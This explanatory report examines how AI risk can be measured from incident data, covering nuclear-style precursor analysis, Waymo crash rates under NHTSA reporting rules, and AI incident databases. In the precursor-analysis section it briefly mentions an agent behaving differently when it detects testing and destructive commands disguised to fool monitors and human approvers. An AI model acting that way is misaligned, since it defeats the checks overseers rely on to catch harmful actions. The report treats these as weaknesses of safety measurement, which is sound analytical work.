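Precursor analysis needs a known design, a list of the paths to disaster, measured failure rates for the barriers along those paths, and compulsory reports of failures that did no harm. The nuclear industry has all four, though with gaps. For example, the rules do not usually require a report when one of several redundant pumps fails, and one of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection instead of a report.

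Some laws now require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but the steps that follow a report are less developed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares AI with nine industries, including nuclear power, and describes the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as immature.

The design of an AI system is only partly known. A company can draw a diagram of the system around its model, showing which tools an AI agent can use, which actions need a person's approval and what the monitoring software checks. But the model itself is a very large set of numbers produced by training, and nobody can yet work out from them every circumstance in which it would do something dangerous. Wei and Heim also warn that new capabilities may appear unexpectedly after release. Unlike a reactor's pumps, which do not acquire new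 functions, a model that turns out to be good at finding software flaws could open a path to harm that did not exist when the analysts drew their diagram.

Researchers have described many ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but these scenarios fall far short of a model with a probability at every branch. Deliberate misuse is especially hard to model because, unlike a burst pipe, a person trying to build a weapon will look for the weakest barrier and try another route when the first one fails. The barriers' average failure rates could therefore be misleadingly low.

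Srivastava and Sah attempt part of this in a published framework that separates the chance of a failure from the chance that the failure leads to harm. They show that, under certain assumptions, the chance that a failure leads to harm equals the chance that a person or system carries out a faulty output. A company could estimate this from how quickly its staff detect errors and how reliably they can override the system. One of the assumptions is that carrying out a faulty output always causes harm, which is too pessimistic for most software.

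They say their numbers are illustrations. For the trading firm Knight Capital, they rated the level of automation at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and used that rating as the probability that a failure would lead to harm. They then assumed a maximum loss of $500 million and calculated from the actual loss of $440 million that each software update had a 98% chance of failing. A single incident cannot establish that rate, because a firm whose updates failed 5% of the time could have had the same loss.

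A method closer to the nuclear one may be feasible for narrow AI systems. For example, a company might have three barriers to stop a coding agent from deleting its main database: a permission check, a monitoring program and an engineer who approves risky commands. The company could plant 1,000 destructive commands and find that the barriers miss 2%, 5% and 10% of them. If the barriers fail independently, one destructive command in 10,000 gets through all three. When a real command passes the first two and the engineer stops it, the incident scores 10%, the chance that the engineer would have missed it. The company should take that incident far more seriously than 50 commands that the permission check blocked.

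The weak point would be the assumption that the barriers fail independently, because a command disguised well enough to fool the monitor may also fool the engineer. The test results could also mislead if the agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. The method would be harder to apply to a catastrophe than to a lost database. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, several of the barriers to mass casualties would lie outside the company, in laboratories and among suppliers, and nobody could safely test the whole sequence 1,000 times to see how often they hold.

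## Driverless car crashes counted against known mileage

Driverless cars probably have the best incident data of any use of AI. American companies must report their crashes to the government, one company also publishes how many miles its cars drive, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Anyone can therefore work out that company's crash rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers. AI incident databases built from news reports have no comparable figure for how much the AI systems are used.

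Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Independent researchers using a different method also found a large reduction, but there is much less evidence on deaths.

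### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the order names 106 companies, including carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and the more common driver assistance systems, which steer and brake but need an attentive human. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software handed over control just before the crash.

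NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a serious crash after learning of it. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or if an airbag inflated. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle is towed. Operators of these systems report less serious crashes monthly. Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

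Until the 2025 amendment took effect that June, operators had to report any crash that damaged property. Now they must report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. If a delivery van scratches a stationary robotaxi, the operator may no longer have to report it, but the operator must still report the crash if the robotaxi scratches the van.

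Near misses don't count under either version. A robotaxi that runs a red light and hits nobody has not had a crash.

### The same crashes under different thresholds

To see how the amendment changes a count, suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 crashes a year, all between two vehicles. Forty cause an injury or more than $1,000 of damage, and the robotaxi hit the other vehicle in five of these. The other 60 are scrapes, and the robotaxi hit the other vehicle in 15 of them.

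| | Old rule | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger crashes | 40 | 40 |
| Scrapes where the robotaxi struck | 15 | 15 |
| Scrapes where the other vehicle struck | 45 | 0 |
| Reported crashes | 100 | 55 |
| Share where the robotaxi struck | 20% | 36% |

The new rule cuts the count by almost half, although the cars drive exactly as before. It removes only crashes in which somebody else hit a robotaxi, so the robotaxis also appear to have become more aggressive.

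Real data are just as sensitive to the definition. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) assembles 2,450 distinct crashes involving automated driving systems from 2021 to 2026 and applies several tests of severity to them.

| Test | Crashes that pass |
| --- | --- |
| Any reported crash | 2,450 |
| Evident injury, airbag, or either vehicle towed | 1,052 |
| Evident injury, airbag, or the other vehicle towed | 384 |
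| Evident injury or airbag | 319 |
| A reasonable person would, or might, have told the police | 626 |

Towing makes so much difference because operators send a truck for any automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is trivial. A human-driven car that gets towed is usually badly damaged. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, while the other vehicle needed one in 159.

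Duplicate reports also inflate the count. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both used to report each Cruise crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) cleaned the data for July 2021 to December 2024 in *Rise of the machines* and found that 1,692 records described 977 incidents. The 2025 amendment ended most of this double reporting, which lowers the number of records without preventing any crashes.

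The total will probably keep rising. Even with the higher threshold, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, probably because the vehicles are driving more. According to industry estimates that Mengesha and colleagues cite, American autonomous vehicles drove about 26 million miles in the year to June 2024 and about 75 million in the following 11 months. If safety and reporting had stayed the same, that increase would have almost tripled crash reports.

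### How Waymo calculates its crash rates

Waymo starts with the crashes it has reported to NHTSA and keeps those in which something touched a Waymo car that had no human driver and was not parked. It sorts them by severity and divides the count at each level by the number of driverless miles. It includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault because police databases of human drivers' crashes include them too.

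| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The rate in the first row equals about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with more than 1,000 at the human rate. The last row is based on only three crashes, where 58 were expected.

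The human benchmark is harder to calculate than Waymo's own rate. It uses police-reported crashes from the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars spend most of their time. Robotaxis go where the passengers are, mostly in dense areas where everyone crashes more often. This adjustment raised the human benchmarks by 18% to 29% when the company introduced it in October 2024, according to release notes from Waymo (2025).

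The benchmark for injuries also includes an estimate of crashes that were never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. If police records contain the other 68%, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68). This correction favors Waymo, but without it the benchmark would still be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than that. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction.

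Analysts can easily understate the human crash rate by dividing crashes, instead of crashed vehicles, by miles driven. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits someone has the same record as either driver, yet it would look twice as dangerous when compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Crashes in American police reports involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead of vehicles nearly halves the human rate.

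Waymo no longer compares its property-damage-only crashes with those of human drivers, because no database of human crashes follows the lopsided reporting rule that NHTSA introduced in 2025. The company had already called that benchmark its least trustworthy. Crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags are still reportable as before, so the series in the table could continue.

### How the figures hold up

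Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. To account for underreporting, they read the description of every automated crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, rather than adding missing crashes to the human total. Of the 736 crashes, 159 (22%) met that test. One of the others, in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park, did not qualify as a crash at all.

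Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes that passed, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Despite this agreement, the benchmarks differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for underreporting explains part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, and does not adjust for where robotaxis drive. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first benchmark and 47% below the second. The second comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that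 nobody would have reported to the police. Still, it shows that Waymo's lower crash rate is more certain than the size of the reduction.

Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. About half of the driverless Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang compared crashes of similar severity and found that someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about two fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, though avoiding injuries because a car is empty is also a real benefit, as long as robotaxis don't add much traffic.

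The data still come from the companies themselves. Consumer Reports (2025), an American consumer organisation, complained that the amended order did not meaningfully address underreporting. Waymo has many sensors and faces heavy fines, so it is unlikely to miss or hide many injury crashes, but its descriptions of them may be less neutral. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the operators' written accounts. In 26 cases the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the text.

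The results also do not show that Waymo is as safe as it should be. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard to meet. The results may not apply outside Waymo's present cities, which get little snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that its cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

### Why company totals are not comparable

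In the IIHS data, Waymo had 488 crashes and Cruise, then its main rival, had 141. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that the two companies had filed with Californian regulators and found that Cruise had the higher crash rate per mile. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, and Cruise's crashed much more often. The comparison covered only about a million Waymo miles and three quarters of a million Cruise miles. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

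NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that companies need not disclose their mileage or how many vehicles they operate. Only Waymo regularly publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often other companies' vehicles crash.

Occasional figures from a company are of limited help in comparing crash rates. TechSpot reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, with human safety monitors on board, had four crashes in their first 250,000 miles or so, which is about 16 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in 50 million miles in the IIHS data, or about seven per million. But because Tesla's rate is based on only four crashes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about four to 41 per million, so the two fleets could have the same underlying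 rate. Tesla had also redacted its reports so heavily that outsiders could not tell how serious most of the crashes were.

Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo entered "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" in the data for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Someone who took this as a list of all driverless crashes would attribute nearly all of them to Waymo.

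Comparisons are even harder for driver assistance systems, because most of the cars belong to private owners. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of many crashes that a competitor without such data would miss, so it may report more crashes even if its system is safer.

### What zero crashes can prove

Waymo needed fewer miles to show an improvement in injury crashes than it will need for deaths. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made this point when the company had driven 6.1 million automated miles with trained staff at the wheel. Those miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, which are far more frequent than severe ones.

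If a company has had no events of a given type, its observed rate is zero, but the true rate is almost certainly higher. A standard result called the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the true rate.

Suppose serious crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn = 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the company would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one serious crash. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

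Waymo has had no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its cities, which it presents as a 100% reduction in each. The evidence is stronger in cities where it has driven more miles because, by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such crashes is about three divided by the miles driven when none have occurred.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
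| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's crash rate is very likely less than a third of the human rate. In Austin, its lower rate is only just statistically significant. Waymo had no such crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two on average over the same distance, and none about 15% of the time by luck alone. Its record there is therefore compatible with its cars being somewhat more dangerous than human drivers.

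### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

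Measuring the death rate takes far longer. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, and a safer fleet would need even more.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but they were not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not publish them separately. That category contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal unless some police reports are still missing.

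The 3 in the rule rises to 4.7 for one event, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound, per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison for these figures than RAND's 1.09, which counts people killed rather than fatal crashes and covers all American roads, including freeways. Human drivers in their study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles on city roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The upper bound for Waymo is below this human rate if only one of its three crashes was fatal, and slightly above it if two or three were. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

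A lower death rate is still plausible. Two fatal crashes would be a third of the six that human drivers would have had over that distance. Waymo's cars have no driver who could be drunk or texting, and the company's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulations itself, and the records of mines and airlines are a reason not to infer a death rate from less serious accidents.

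### Software updates and faults that every car shares

The rule of three assumes that the crash rate stays the same over all n miles. But Waymo changes its software repeatedly and pools the miles from every version, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. If only the last 20 million miles came from the current version, and nobody had died in them, the upper bound for that version would be 15 deaths per 100 million miles. Older miles are still evidence, since a new version usually resembles its predecessor, but how much weight to give them is a matter of engineering judgement. Waymo tests each version before release and uses those tests, not past mileage, to decide whether it is safe enough.

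New types of road raise the same problem. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. It said nobody had crashed or been hurt. If so, these events would add nothing to a crash count. Nobody could have predicted them from the 82% figure either, because it covers only surface streets.

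The assumption that crashes are independent may also be wrong for driverless cars, because every car in a fleet may run the same faulty software. When a human driver misreads a road sign, other drivers are no more likely to misread it. Suppose a hidden software fault appears on average once every 500 million miles and kills 20 people before the company can stop its cars. That averages four deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate that RAND used. Yet the fleet would have a 58% chance of driving 271 million miles without the fault appearing. The rule of three could still put an upper bound on how often such a fault appears, but not on how many people it would kill.

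## AI incident databases built from news reports

Waymo must report its crashes and publishes its mileage, but most uses of AI have no comparable records, so anyone who wants to know what has gone wrong relies largely on the press. Three public databases collect reported incidents: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

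### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit an article to the AIID, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Under the current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system was involved, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They also ask whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. A court case that a chatbot invents in a lawyer's private draft is not an incident, but it can become one when the lawyer files the draft.

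Each AIID entry represents an event, so a later article or lawsuit about the same event goes into the existing entry. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

The OECD monitor is automated. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service groups articles about the same event and tags those that mention AI. Language models then label each group, and each article in it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the articles get different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model compares the new case with the ten most similar entries to determine whether to merge them. The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

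| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who finds cases | The public and editors | Automated news feed | Editors |
| Who admits them | Editors | Language models | Editors |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near miss involving AI | Harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
| Date | When the harm occurred, if known | A full date | A year |

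The date recorded for an incident is not always when the harm occurred. If AIID editors cannot establish that date, they use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report. AIAAIC's website has listed entries by the year editors added them, according to a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. A yearly count from such a page measures how many entries the editors added that year, whenever the incidents occurred.

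Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or create an entry for every family. In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, the twelve matching AIID entries for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Two entries about general patterns accounted for nearly all of those cases.

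### Different totals for the same period

Stanford HAI's latest AI Index reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025. It also reports 435 incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor for January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. At that average, the OECD monitor would add about 3,900 entries a year, about eleven times the AIID's 2025 total.

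The OECD's own description gives a daily average of around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another, equivalent to about 3,650 or 10,950 a year. The monthly figures fit the lower number better.

The gap between databases can be wider for a single subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These counts exclude duplicates, so they are not each database's full total, but a ratio of 24 to 1 between the OECD monitor and the AIID is hard to explain by overlap alone.

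More entries do not necessarily mean more events. Mengesha and colleagues examined what entries about chatbots and self-harm in the United States described in two databases.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor, separate individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
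| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

The OECD monitor had over six times as many matching entries as the AIID in 2025, but half as many individual cases. Most of the monitor's other entries were duplicates or articles about a general problem. Both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases, but the numbers are so small that the agreement could be a coincidence.

Totals for past years also change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to earlier years, so published charts may not match the live database. In September 2026, for example, its front page showed a new entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to monitor his estranged wife and was arrested in 2022.

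### What moves the totals besides danger

Press attention has probably pushed incident totals up since late 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, sorted the AI Incident Database's news reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018, but coverage of robots then declined, and reports about ChatGPT surged in 2023. A fall in robot entries after 2018 therefore doesn't mean that robots became safer.

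Familiarity, by contrast, reduces the share of incidents that get reported. The first lawyer to cite cases invented by a chatbot may make national headlines, but the five-hundredth may not even make the local paper. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that this underreporting is growing and affects the AIID far more than public attention does. That may be true of routine failures, but estimates by Mengesha and colleagues imply that the fraction of self-harm incidents reported has risen. Which effect is larger probably depends on the type of harm.

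Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories. This bias mainly makes the total too low, but it can also distort the trend. If AI use grows fastest in countries whose newspapers the editors do not read, they will miss a growing share of incidents and the total will rise too slowly. If the editors start searching in more languages, the total will rise even if nothing else changes.

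Submission drives and staffing levels can raise or lower incident counts. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, reported that the number of incidents in the AIID had more than doubled that year. Yet Chen and colleagues found a dip in reports for 2022, which they attributed to data collection and not to fewer incidents. Both findings can be true if the editors spent much of 2022 adding older cases. Adding old cases raises the totals for earlier years and makes recent growth look smaller, while a shortage of editors lowers the count for whichever year they are working on.

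The AIID's merging rules slow its growth. Editors can file a repeated failure of the same system as a "variant" of a known incident, so a popular chatbot that makes the same mistake a thousand times does not necessarily add a thousand entries. Another rule can raise the count by allowing separate entries for a coordinated campaign and a notable episode within it.

The OECD monitor tends to split events, which raises its total. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Suppose a teenager dies in March after long conversations with a chatbot. The parents sue in June, a judge holds a hearing in October, and the company settles the following January. The AIID should have one entry for this, dated March. The OECD monitor could have four, one of them dated the following year, unless its software groups them.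 This splitting alone would make the total grow as more cases reach the courts.

Some entries turn out not to involve AI, such as when a suspected deepfake proves to be a genuine recording. AIID editors are supposed to revise or remove these entries, but corrections take time, so the latest year probably contains more of these mistakes than earlier years. This slightly exaggerates recent growth. The total also leaves out cases where AI causes harm and nobody realises it, and news reports can't be used to correct that omission.

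The OECD replaced its older machine-learning software with language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, comparing counts from before and after that date is risky.

Nobody has measured the size of most of these effects, so the direction of their combined effect is unknown. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They add that a lack of entries for a country or industry is not evidence that it had no incidents.

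### What a catalogue of AI agents shows about its sources

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller collection, which makes the influence of sources easier to see. It contains public reports about AI agents from 2022 to early September 2026. The search covered 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. Merging 115 duplicates among 602 candidates left 487 records. The registry separates events that had harmed someone from those that only showed what could happen.

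| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involved actual harm, but this share mostly reflects how many flaws security researchers disclosed. If they had disclosed twice as many, the catalogue would be much larger and the share much lower, even if agents had behaved the same way.

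A single website can visibly change the share of recorded incidents that involve harm. Kumar and colleagues looked more closely at 336 records in which a generative AI system had itself taken the action, and found that 24% involved harm. One security website was the main source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved actual harm. Excluding those 75 raises the share to 31%.

The registry also links greater autonomy to more harm, but most of that link appears to come from differences in who reported the incidents. Among the 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. Many of the assistant records came from researchers who reported flaws before anyone was hurt. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the share of records involving harm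 ranged only from 34% to 45% across levels. The reweighting is rough because some groups contain only one or two records.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that none of their counts can be used to estimate how often agents fail, how risky a company's products are or how well safeguards work. This warning is more credible because their employer sells security products for AI agents and could benefit from alarming statistics.

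### Are severe entries more reliable?

If counts depend so much on which minor cases journalists and editors notice, counting only severe ones might seem safer. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AIID and rate the harm in ten categories, and it lets users select incidents above a chosen severity.

MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no percentage, and human agreement on such questions can be mediocre. In the study of incidents involving children, two people judging whether an incident carried a plausible worst-case risk had an agreement score of 0.58, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tracker's task is different, so it may do better or worse.

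Even an accurate classifier can give a misleading count of rare events. Suppose a database has 1,000 entries, of which ten are severe. A model finds all ten but also wrongly labels 2% of the other 990 as severe, which adds about 20. Two thirds of the entries labeled severe are mistakes, although the model classified 98% of the database correctly. If the number of minor entries doubles, the number labeled severe will rise from about 30 to about 50 without any additional severe incident. Somebody therefore needs to read the entries labeled severe before counting them, which is feasible because there are few.

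The severity scale in MIT's tracker has also changed. An earlier version rated harm in 13 categories, three more than the new one. An incident's overall severity can be its highest rating in any category, so having fewer categories gives it fewer chances of a high score. Counts from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Journalists are more likely to report a death than an AI system misstating a refund policy, and their interest in deaths is less likely to fade as AI becomes familiar. The share of incidents that journalists report should therefore be higher and more stable for severe incidents than for minor ones.

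It can be harder to establish what AI contributed to a harm than to confirm that the harm occurred. In October 2024 a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich, and the AIID has an entry for the attack because he reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it. Whether this was an AI incident under the database's own test depends on whether he would have attacked the children in much the same way without a chatbot, which is difficult to determine.

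The entry appeared in September 2026, almost two years after the attack, and its source was a news report on the man's trial. If severe cases often depend on evidence that comes out in court, the count for the most recent years will be too low until the trials are over. Heavy coverage of deaths can also make a count too high. In the OECD monitor, the 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm contained only three separate individual cases. A severe entry is good evidence that something terrible happened, but anyone counting such entries still needs to check for duplicates and what role AI played.

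### Dividing incidents by usage

The severity ratings don't adjust for exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, tries to do so by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage.

The incident index combines four series: AIID entries about generative or frontier AI, lawsuits about such systems, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and removed content. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT users, the number of Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. The researchers set each series to 1 in 2023 and average the series in each index, counting business spending twice because the other four usage series mostly reflect consumers.

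By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by about 80%. The researchers recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The decline therefore does not depend on any single source, but the versions share most of their data, and this test cannot detect a bias that affects every series.

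The ratio is a rate of reports, so it depends on both the incident rate and the fraction of incidents reported. If the incident rate had stayed the same, the fraction reported would have had to fall by four fifths to produce this drop. If that fraction had halved, the incident rate would still have fallen by about 60%.

Two of the four series could hardly have kept up with usage, which may help explain why the fall of four fifths sounds implausible. AIID entries roughly doubled over the period, and Atherton and McGregor list the editors' limited capacity among the things that determine coverage. If harms had grown nineteenfold along with usage, the editors probably could not have entered nineteen times as many incidents.

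The lawsuits include copyright cases, such as one that Canadian newspapers brought against OpenAI. Publishers who object to how a company trained its model may sue once, however much people use the model. Dividing the number of these lawsuits by usage will therefore show improvement whenever AI becomes more popular.

The company figures probably have the opposite bias, because better detection finds more violations and a banned account may represent a harm that never happened. The researchers argue that the true decline is therefore larger than their estimate, but this follows only if detection improved or the share of prevented harms grew, since a constant distortion cancels out when each series is divided by its own starting value. The improvement is much smaller in the only comparison that uses the same company for both numbers. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a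 factor of 5.1 and daily messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the figures per message fell by only about 12%.

Missing data is another weakness. Anthropic reported no content to the American child-protection centre in 2023 and has no figures for banned accounts that year, so the researchers cannot have set its series to 1 in 2023. The published results also do not fit a simple average. Removing one of four series can raise their average by at most a third, from 3.77 to 5.03, but the paper gives 5.94 for the incident index without the AIID, so the calculation must include an adjustment that the description leaves out.

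The finding that usage grew faster than reported incidents is still convincing because the gap is so large, but the 80% figure deserves little weight. AI also plausibly became safer per use, at least for some common harms. Mengesha and colleagues support this with a separate estimate that harm per conversation about self-harm fell by nearly half.

The researchers caution that they have only three yearly data points, that the incident index is "a very noisy signal", and that the ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed. They also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If so, the chance of a disaster could rise even while average harm per use falls.

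### Deepfakes, fraud and the risk of catastrophe

About half of the incidents in the AIID now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to MIT's tracker. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share that MIT attributes to unreliable or incapable systems has fallen. Algorithmic discrimination was already a common subject before ChatGPT.

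These harms can be serious for the victims, but few of them could lead to mass casualties in any known way. If criminals clone twice as many voices to defraud pensioners, the total will rise noticeably, but the rise will provide almost no evidence about whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, which depends on different abilities and safeguards. In the mining data, the link between minor and fatal accidents had the most support where both involved the same hazard, and here the hazards mostly differ.

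A rise in deepfakes could be a sign of poor safety practices across the industry, since a company that releases an image generator without basic protections may be careless with more dangerous systems too. But a few determined fraudsters using an open-source tool could produce the same rise, and the two cases would look the same in the totals.

The AIID's rules also exclude many of the events that would be most informative about catastrophe. Editors normally leave out failures that occur only in testing, as well as demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. When a robot moves dangerously, the event counts as a near miss if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

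These rules make sense for a record of harm, but nuclear analysts looking for precursors also score events that the plant's own backup systems contained. If a model answered a user with dangerous instructions for growing a virus and the company's filter blocked them at the last moment, a precursor analyst would want to know how often that filter fails. The event would probably not count as an incident under the AIID's rules, even if the company made it public.

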